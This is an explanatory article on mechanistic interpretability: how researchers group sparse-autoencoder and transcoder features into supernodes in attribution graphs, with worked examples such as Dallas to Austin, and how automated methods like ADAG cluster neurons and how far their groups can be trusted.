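# Grouping neural network features into supernodes, families and hierarchies

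## What is being grouped, and what it would mean for a group to be real

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. A language model has thousands or millions of these parts, and several hundred can matter for a single predicted word. Researchers therefore merge parts into groups, label each group (for example, "Texas" or "numbers ending in 5"), and describe the computation as a few groups acting on one another. Even with a good label, a group may exist only in the analyst's description and not match any division in the network.

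### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score called a logit for every token that could come next. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to sum to one gives probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Most language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that makes their parts easier to separate. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of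 its own. A final matrix converts it into logits.

Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and contains the neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and contributes a fixed vector multiplied by that number. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, an analyst can estimate how much any one neuron added to the logit of a given answer.

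Many neurons don't stand for one thing, which makes them poor parts to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks.

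*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), and a colour is represented by the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its amount in the mix. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), so they can't be told apart. If no colour may mix more than two of the three, salmon is excluded and every remaining colour has its own point. The packing can be decoded as long as few concepts are active at once.

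Training can produce a mixed neuron without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It rebuilds a model's activation vector **x** as

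**x** ≈ **b** + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(**x**) is the strength of that direction on this input, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the rebuilding error and also the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero on any one input. Each direction, together with its strength, is a feature, and the full set is a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, and in their largest run into 131,072. The researcher picks the number, and a larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one had a single broad feature.

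An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the layer computed them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used the same architecture to predict an MLP's output from its input, and called the result a transcoder. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is therefore the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is the same for every input.

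There is some direct evidence that the change of target helps. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained both tools on a model built so that its MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's vectors were closer to the true ones, with an average cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) 52.6% higher than the SAE's. But transcoders are somewhat less flexible, as *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out, because an SAE can work directly on the residual stream while a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate.

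*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of "feature" in the field: single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and components of a circuit. In work on grouping, "feature" usually means a dictionary element, and "neuron" means a unit of the network itself.

Neurons are still useful units of analysis alongside features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained one linear correction on their combined output. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but was worse at reconstructing the MLP's output vectors. They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" account for between 58% and 83% of all feature activations.

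### Attribution graphs and their size

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one output on one prompt. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from node s to node t has the value aₛwₛₜ, the activation of s times the weight connecting it to t. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input. To make this sum exact, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

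The graph describes an imperfect stand-in for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. They chose prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder than average. For any single prompt, they add the errors back as constants, which restores the output exactly but does not guarantee that the stand-in computes it the way the model does.

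Around a hundred features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically cuts nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The count depends heavily on the pruning threshold. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports about 585 features for the small open model Gemma-2-2B at one threshold and 40 to 80 at a stricter one, and estimates that annotating a graph by hand takes one to two hours.

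### Why weak parts need grouping

Besides size, the other difficulty is that single features often do too little to explain anything. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts.

For example, suppose a model is choosing between "Austin" and "Houston", and that without ten particular features their logits would be 10.0 and 11.5. Each feature adds 0.3 to the "Austin" logit, so together they raise it to 13.0, which is 1.5 above "Houston". If these are the only two candidates, "Austin" has a probability of 82%. Removing one feature lowers that to 77%, and "Austin" still leads after any four are removed. Removing all ten lowers it to 18%. An analyst who tests the features one at a time will therefore never see the leading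 answer change, even though removing all ten changes it.

To ablate a part of the model, a researcher sets its activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and runs the model again. Steering is more general: the researcher multiplies or adds to an activation and checks whether the output changes as expected from the label. Patel and colleagues steered groups of features for the unstated middle step in questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas". Setting a group's activations to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

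Ameisen and colleagues often reverse a group's sign instead, because zeroing it tends to change too little. On the prompt 36+59, reversing the group for "ends in 6" made Claude 3.5 Haiku output 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one 9+9 would give. By the same reasoning, reversing the group for "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model output 91, so the mechanism is probably less tidy than the first result suggests.

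These experiments show that the members of a group jointly affect the output, but not that they belong together. In the Austin example, any ten features that add 0.3 each would produce the same numbers, even if they had nothing else in common.

Arithmetic may be such a case. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226−68=". They found no neuron that computes 158. One neuron is active when a subtraction's result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to other patterns, such as an even first operand. Each neuron that favours 158 raises its logit slightly, and together these increases make 158 the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules whose effects add up, with no single algorithm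 behind them. When they ablated every neuron of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts that the type covers dropped by an average of 29%, from a starting level of 95%. It didn't drop further partly because the other heuristics still supported the right answer. They acknowledge that the types rest on human definitions, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the heuristics' effects add up than it is for any particular way of grouping them.

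### Four senses of "real"

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models consist of individual features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and took no side. The same question applies to groups, which also depend on a choice of how to group the features. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns" to neural networks. On this lenient view, a higher-level description can be real without matching a dedicated mechanism. More specific standards for a group of features or neurons are that its members do the same job, that the rest of the model responds only to their total, that gaps separate it from other groups, and that it recurs in other training runs. A group can meet one of these standards and fail another, so each standard needs its own test.

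Members of a group do the same job if similar inputs activate them and they change the output in similar ways. In *ADAG*, a system that forms groups automatically, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has settled in advance what makes a group good, then ask for members with similar roles and no opposing effects on the output. Testing this means comparing inputs and effects over many prompts, and the result depends on which prompts are used. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The model is completing an acronym and only the initial D matters, so the three are interchangeable. They might not be on a prompt where capitalization mattered.

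The requirement that the model respond only to the total is stricter. If one of the ten features doubles its contribution to 0.6 and another is removed, the total is still 3.0. If nothing downstream changes, then "this group contributes 3.0" leaves out nothing that matters. For this to hold throughout an attribution graph, the weight from member i to target t must have the form cᵢvₜ for every target, so that all targets receive multiples of the same sum, Σcᵢaᵢ. The condition fails if one member also feeds a feature that the other nine do not. The arithmetic neurons share a job but don't meet this condition. The logit of 158 depends only on the sum of what the "even operand" and "150 to 180" neurons add to it, but the two respond to different inputs and raise different sets of other numbers. Researchers test the condition by substituting activations from one input into another, and formal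 versions of that test exist.

A group should be separated from its surroundings by a gap, meaning that its members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders and few cases fall in between. The silhouette score, a common measure of this, runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when groups blur into one another. On questions about state capitals, the method that Arora and colleagues adopted scores 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, so its groups are poorly separated even where their labels make sense. A series of features that each cover a slightly higher range of numbers than the last would share a function but have no gaps between them. By contrast, when Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted transcoder features by their similarity to the nearest neuron, the neuron features formed a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders.

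Researchers can test whether a feature is an accident of training by checking whether it recurs when they train again. They can retrain the whole model or, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did, keep the model fixed and retrain only the dictionary from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with roughly 9% of the others. With a million features, the figures were 91% and about 1%. The contrast is large, but their summary that only neuron features recur is a little too strong, because about half of the recurring features in the million-feature transcoder are not copies of neurons.

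Many features that fail to recur in a second run still pick out something definite in the text, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the selected transcoder feature contained the right phrase 76% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. A group of such features could still be stable if two runs divide the same material differently but arrive at the same total. Matching individual features would not detect this. Recurrence can also mislead, because both runs share the same data, architecture and training objective, and a group may recur because of a bias in the method.

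## Grouping features by hand in an attribution graph

Researchers usually merge an attribution graph's nodes by hand to make it readable. Ameisen and colleagues set out the procedure in March 2025 and named the merged sets supernodes. A node is one feature at one token position, so a feature active on two tokens counts as two nodes, which can go into different supernodes. The researcher prunes the graph, labels the remaining features, decides which aspect of them matters for the prompt, and merges the features that share it. Finally, the researcher changes the activation of a whole supernode in the original model and checks whether the rest of the network responds as the simplified graph predicts.

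### Pruning and labelling

Pruning needs no judgment once someone has chosen a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If a node supplies half the input of a feature that itself supplies 40% of the output's input, that path has a strength of 0.2. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

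A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the program keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for 80% of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary. For one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95% leaves 236 nodes, the default leaves 55, and 70% leaves 27.

To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages on which it is most active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and those in late layers often promote particular words, so they get labels such as "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but found human ones more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong, which can put a feature in the wrong group. In arithmetic, where the team could check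 a feature against every input, they found that a feature they had labeled as detecting any sum ending in 5 actually detected "6 plus 9".

### The acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues' first worked example uses a fictional organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG". The three features for "digital" are interchangeable here because only the initial matters. They have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one "Digital" supernode. "Analytics" and "Group" also get supernodes. Each word's supernode feeds features that promote its initial in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". Supernodes for "say DA_" and "say DAG" come later in the graph. The word supernodes also have direct edges to the output.

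"National" has very little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by changing where the model attends. The graph omits this effect because it holds attention fixed. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features, has since added graphs that also trace attention.

To test the diagram, they reversed the sign of every activation in one group at a time. Reversing a word's group lowered the activations in the group for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered those in "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" barely affected the output until they multiplied its activation by −5 instead of −1. That group contains a single feature, while "say D_" contains six, so the size of an effect depends partly on how many features the analyst puts in the group.

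The method guarantees some of this agreement. Ameisen and colleagues compute the MLP outputs for a range of layers with the altered activations, hold those outputs fixed, and run the model normally from the end of the range. With attention also fixed, a group's direct effect on the next group will almost certainly match the graph, because both come from the same linear weights. The effects further along are the informative ones, especially the effect on the model's final output. Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each group, the range of layers that lowered the answer's logit the most, so the reported effects are near the largest the method can produce.

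### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities.

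The graph contains both routes. The "Dallas" group feeds "Texas", the "capital" group feeds "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin". Other positive edges run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features without passing through "Texas". When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

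They then built the same kind of graph for a prompt about Oakland, took the "California" features from it, and activated them on the Dallas prompt while inhibiting "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for the grouping than a drop in the probability of "Austin", because the swap produced the specific new answer that the grouping predicted. Some other swaps, in which the inserted features represented places that are not US states, needed larger activations.

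However, the swap gives better evidence about the features it added than about the ones it removed. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) also got "Sacramento" on the Dallas prompt, in a smaller model, by steering with a California feature, and does not mention suppressing "Texas" to get that result. If adding California features is enough, the swap is a weak test of whether each feature in the "Texas" group belongs there.

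Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any perturbation, so they could not have regrouped features to make a test succeed. But they selected the examples they published, which they present as successes, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### What makes features belong together

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or similar links to the input tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. The choice of criterion depends on the claim the researcher wants to make about the mechanism. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction.

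These criteria can conflict. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is active where "Austin" is the likely next word but makes the model less likely to say it. The feature fits with the "say Austin" features by context but not by effect. They found similar features in many graphs and suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

Another feature in the same graph responds to law and government in Texas. On the Dallas prompt, only the Texas part of its meaning matters, so it can join the "Texas" group. On a prompt about courts, the legal part might matter more, and the same feature could be grouped with features for other states' laws, even though its meaning would be the same.

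This may be why Ameisen and colleagues found no automated method that covered all the groupings they needed. They tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph. One explanation is that the algorithms were too crude, and later programs use richer measures of similarity. The other is that the basis for the hand-made groups changes from claim to claim, so a fixed measure can't reproduce them.

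Merging across token positions is easier to justify. Lindsey and colleagues often saw one feature active on several neighbouring tokens, usually with similar edges at each one. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) builds that merge into the dictionary by training it on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation, so that a feature appears once per turn instead of once per token.

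### Why there are so many similar features

Ameisen and colleagues argue, under the heading "Similar Features and Supernodes", that a single feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to one component of the model's mechanism. A supernode is meant to capture the whole component. They call forming supernodes "inherently somewhat subjective", but think it is necessary to make the key mechanisms clear.

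One likely reason for the surplus is that a large dictionary divides concepts too finely, as with the many features that promote "during". A smaller transcoder would have broader features but would capture less of the computation, so Ameisen and colleagues keep the large one and merge its features by hand. They expect this merging to lose some information.

Features also repeat across layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so anything an early layer wrote becomes a smaller share of the total unless later layers write it again. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer has a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder instead, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later ones. This collapses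 the path into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it loses a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, and that loop may be a real part of the model's computation.

What a group represents depends on which of these explanations is right. If the dictionary has split one feature into several, merging them restores something the model treats as a unit. If several layers repeat the same work, the group stands for a sequence of real steps. If the features are separate partial rules that happen to favour the same answer, the analyst has imposed the grouping. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an unresolved case. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" alongside features for "-ent" itself. The model may find rhymes by combining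 several imperfect rules, or the extra features may be an artefact of splitting in the transcoder, and a single supernode labelled "rhymes with bent" would look the same in either case.

### What merging hides

To calculate the edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues first add up the edges from all members of the sending group to each member of the receiving group. They then average these totals over the receiving group, giving more weight to members that get a larger share of their input from outside that group.

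Suppose that, on the Dallas prompt, one "say Austin" feature adds 3 to the logit for "Austin" and the feature that discourages the word subtracts 2. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the rescaling of each node's inputs.) If a researcher merges the two, the diagram has a single edge of +1. A lone feature that adds 1 would give an identical diagram, although it would behave very differently:

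| Change | Merged pair (+3 and −2) | Lone feature (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Halve the promoting feature | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Remove the discouraging feature | +3 | +1 (nothing to remove) |
| Reverse the whole group | −1 | −1 |

The last row is the standard test, which can't distinguish the two cases. But a small shift in the balance between the two features can switch the group from promoting "Austin" to suppressing it.

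The preference for effects of the same sign should keep such a pair in separate groups. But two features can have effects of the same sign on one target and opposite signs on another, and a researcher who checks only the targets that matter for the claim may miss this. Averaging over the receiving group also hides differences. If one of two equally weighted members receives +2 and the other receives nothing, the diagram again has an edge of +1. The diagram also omits edges between members of the same group.

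### The "synergy" feature

Some supernodes contain features that are only loosely connected with their label. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, and the graph has two main routes to that answer. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote sports in general. In the other, the name activates basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

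Ameisen and colleagues put a wide mix of features into the group for the name "Michael Jordan". Some respond to "Michael", one in the first layer responds to the full name, and others respond to other celebrities. They also included features with several unrelated meanings, such as one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They allow such a feature in a group if it shares a facet relevant to the prompt.

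The rule is sensible for this one prompt because the "synergy" feature is active on the name and contributes to the answer. Leaving it out would understate the name's effect. Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a smaller effect on the other group, which is consistent with the two routes running in parallel.

However, a supernode formed in this way is a claim about one prompt, and its membership list doesn't carry over to other prompts without new evidence. In a text about corporate mergers, the "synergy" feature could be strongly active without any connection to basketball, and a researcher who used the group to detect Michael Jordan would get a false alarm. On a prompt about another athlete, some of the celebrity features might be active while the ones for Jordan's name were not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge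 that different members of a category are active on different prompts, which makes it hard to study how far a mechanism generalises.

### Completeness and replacement scores

An attribution graph is often reported with two scores that measure how much of it runs through features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes along unbroken paths from the input tokens. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

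Suppose a chain runs from an input token through two features to the output, and each feature and the output get 90% of their input from the previous step and 10% from errors. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, because an error at any step breaks the path. Long chains therefore lower the replacement score even when every step is well explained. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. For separate transcoders in each layer, the figures were 0.78 and 0.37.

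When a researcher prunes a graph, the discarded nodes count as errors, so the scores also measure how much is lost by pruning. Neuronpedia's replacement score is stricter because it counts only the features that the user has grouped. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the score as the fraction of influence from input to output that flows through these features.

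Neither version measures whether the groups are good. Randomly regrouping all the features in the Dallas supernodes and shuffling the labels would leave both scores unchanged. The scores also use the absolute values of edges, so they can't detect a group whose members oppose each other. Ameisen and colleagues don't try to quantify how coherent their supernodes are, and leave readers to judge. They also don't score their simplified diagrams, which deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting parts such as "this is a math problem" features.

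They tested whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the model. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72. This is good evidence for the graph as a map of individual features, but it isn't evidence about which features belong together.

### circuit-tracer

Researchers outside Anthropic can now follow the whole procedure with the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It computes and prunes the graph, displays each feature with the text that activates it, and lets the user select nodes, merge them, label the groups and change their activations. At publication it worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The package page now lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion, along with a notebook of annotated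 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia offers the same tools in a browser. Users still have to group the features by hand, which Hanna and colleagues name as an obstacle to working at a larger scale.

In the annotated Dallas graph, the "Texas" supernode contains six features from layers 4 to 20, all at the token "Dallas", so one box in the diagram covers much of the model's depth. One of these features is also active on the next token, "is", but that activation is not part of the supernode.

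Hanna and colleagues repeated the California swap on Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the "Texas" features by −4 and setting the "California" features to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" rose from under 4% to 30%, which made it the most likely answer. These are large interventions, and the experiment doesn't include a comparison with equally strong changes to other groups of features.

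In a second example, the intervention worked but didn't establish which label fits the features. Given "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", Gemma normally continues in Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues set a group of 13 features to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English, with "basket for the Boston Celtics". They call these the Spanish features in the text, but the label in the annotated graph is "Spanish / non-English text". Suppressing either kind of feature should produce English, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. Repeating it on a French prompt could distinguish them. Suppressing features for Spanish alone should have little effect there, while suppressing features for non-English text should again switch the model to English.

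## Grouping features by program

Two programs from 2026 form the groups automatically. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, measures what each part of a model does on a set of prompts and clusters the parts that behave alike. Patel and colleagues' pipeline gives a language model a short description of each feature and prompts it to sort the features by meaning. A third approach, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, names each feature by fixed rules and merges features that share a role and a name.

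ADAG is meant to solve a problem with grouping neurons by hand. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the Dallas question and found 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the output. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. But they left the other 234 neurons out of their diagram, and they called for a principled way to cluster them.

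### Describing a neuron by its causes and effects

Arora and colleagues argue that hand labels miss longer-range influences because they rest mainly on the passages that activate a neuron most and the tokens it directly promotes. On web text, they found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama. They also found that, more than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributes most to a prediction is at an earlier token than the one where the model makes the prediction.

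ADAG therefore records two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt. The input attribution has one entry per token, which estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from that token. The output contribution has one entry for each of the model's five likeliest next tokens, which estimates how much the neuron added to that token's logit. If m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ the vector of input token i and yⱼ the logit of candidate j, the entries are

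inputᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ  and  outputⱼ = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

A derivative normally describes only very small changes. The program makes the estimates valid for the whole activation by freezing the network's nonlinear parts, including its attention patterns, at their values on that prompt. The frozen network is linear, so contributions can be added together. As in an attribution graph, the result applies to one prompt and omits any effect the neuron has on where the model attends.

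### From similarities to groups

ADAG compares two neurons on a prompt by computing a, the cosine similarity of their input lists, and b, the cosine similarity of their output lists. It sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is never more than twice the smaller value.

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other mainly promotes "Texas", so a is 0.9 and b is 0.1. The average of a and b is 0.5, the same as for two neurons that are moderately similar in both respects. The harmonic mean is only 0.18, so the program treats the neurons as having different functions. If the second neuron slightly suppressed "Austin" and b were −0.1, the average would still be 0.4, but ADAG's score would be zero. This makes it harder for a neuron that promotes a token to be grouped with one that suppresses it, in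 which case their effects would partly cancel out.

ADAG then averages each pair's score over the prompts where both neurons remain after pruning, and assigns zero if there are no such prompts. A pair with one such prompt can therefore score as high as a pair with fifty.

The last step is spectral clustering, which looks for sets of neurons with strong similarities inside the set and weak ones to everything outside it. With the pairwise scores in a matrix A and each neuron's total score on the diagonal of a matrix D, the program computes

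L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

and takes the eigenvectors that belong to the k smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups. Each neuron's entries in those eigenvectors become its coordinates, and a simpler algorithm, k-means, divides the neurons around k centres.

For example, suppose neurons 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do neurons 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. If we ignore each neuron's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value for all four neurons. The eigenvector for 0.33 is positive for neurons 1 and 2 and negative for 3 and 4, which recovers the two pairs. The jump from 0.33 to 1.83 also indicates that there are two groups.

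Because the method uses the whole pattern of similarities, two neurons that never appear on the same prompt can still be in the same group if both resemble a third neuron. This helps when a model has many features for one job and uses different ones on different prompts, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with the features that promote "during".

### How separate the groups are

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with other clustering methods on 50 questions about state capitals. They wanted groups that are cohesive, similar in size and free of neurons with opposing effects. The table gives their results for 64 groups. Size variation is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. "Normalised" means divided by D, as in the formula for L.

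| Method | Size variation | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean, normalised) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain mean, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Plain mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| k-means on the raw profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

ADAG is much better than plain k-means, but the harmonic mean accounts for only a small part of the difference. Without normalisation, ADAG leaves slightly more opposing pairs than k-means. Normalisation discourages the program from splitting off tiny groups and leaving one huge one, which is likely to contain neurons that oppose each other.

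The measure of opposition is also lenient, because it counts a pair only if the two neurons disagree on every candidate token. It leaves out a pair that disagrees on four tokens and agrees on one.

Even the best silhouette scores are low. For a neuron that is closer to its own group than to any other, the silhouette is 1 − a/b, where a is now its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A neuron with a score of 0.19 is therefore only 19% closer to its own group than to the nearest other one. Many neurons must lie near a boundary, and a slightly different similarity measure would probably move some of them to another group. The groups can still be useful, but scores this low are poor evidence that the model itself contains 64 distinct parts.

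The researcher also has to choose the number of groups. Arora and colleagues use 64 for capitals and 256 for addition. With such weak separation, the eigenvalues are unlikely to show a jump as clear as the one in the four-neuron example. The questions involve several dozen states, so 64 groups leave room for labels such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo". With 16, many states would have to share a group, so Texas having its own is partly a result of choosing 64.

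### Removing the groups one at a time

Ablation gives more independent evidence than the silhouette, which reuses the profiles that formed the groups. Llama normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", at 96.5% probability. When Arora and colleagues zeroed a group labelled "capital city first token", the answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Atlanta is a state capital, and "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", so the model seems to have lost the information about the state while still producing capitals. Zeroing a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

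These results fit the labels, and the program produced both the groups and the labels without human involvement. But the results come from a small part of the graph. Of the 25 groups tested on this prompt, 22 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than three percentage points.

ADAG forms its groups across the whole set of questions, so a researcher can test the same group on several prompts, which is difficult with supernodes made for a single graph. Removing "capital city first token" on a question about Los Angeles changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California", just as it had changed "Austin" to "Texas". Removing the group on a question about Savannah gave "Georgia", but this is weak evidence because the model also favoured "Georgia" when the team removed an unrelated group about Alaska.

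The city groups were less consistent. Removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, so it had a far smaller effect than removing the Dallas group had on "Austin". The model may have another route from Los Angeles to California, or the program may have split the relevant neurons across several groups.

The labels are less dependable than the groups. One language model proposes descriptions of a group's average profile, and another predicts the profile from each description. The program uses the description that gives the best prediction as the label. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas graph, predictions from the program's labels had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input profiles, compared with 0.78 for an expert's labels. For output profiles, the program's labels scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The comparison favours the program, because it could pick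 the best of 20 attempts by the same measure used in the comparison.

A final summary shortens each description to a few words, and the results vary. Group 8 is described as suppressing "factual city answers" in one list and "Phoenix Arizona" in another. When the analysis was repeated on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, removing a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" lowered "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The group seems to deal with capitals in general, so anyone who relied on the label would have overlooked its role in producing "Austin".

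### Addition in 256 groups

The same program works less well on arithmetic. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 two-digit addition problems and divided the neurons into 256 groups. Some groups have recognisable patterns. One, called "Sums near 42", is active mostly when the sum is around 40 or 140, and another is active when the sum is even. On the problem 18+24, however, the answer stayed 42 whichever group the team zeroed or doubled.

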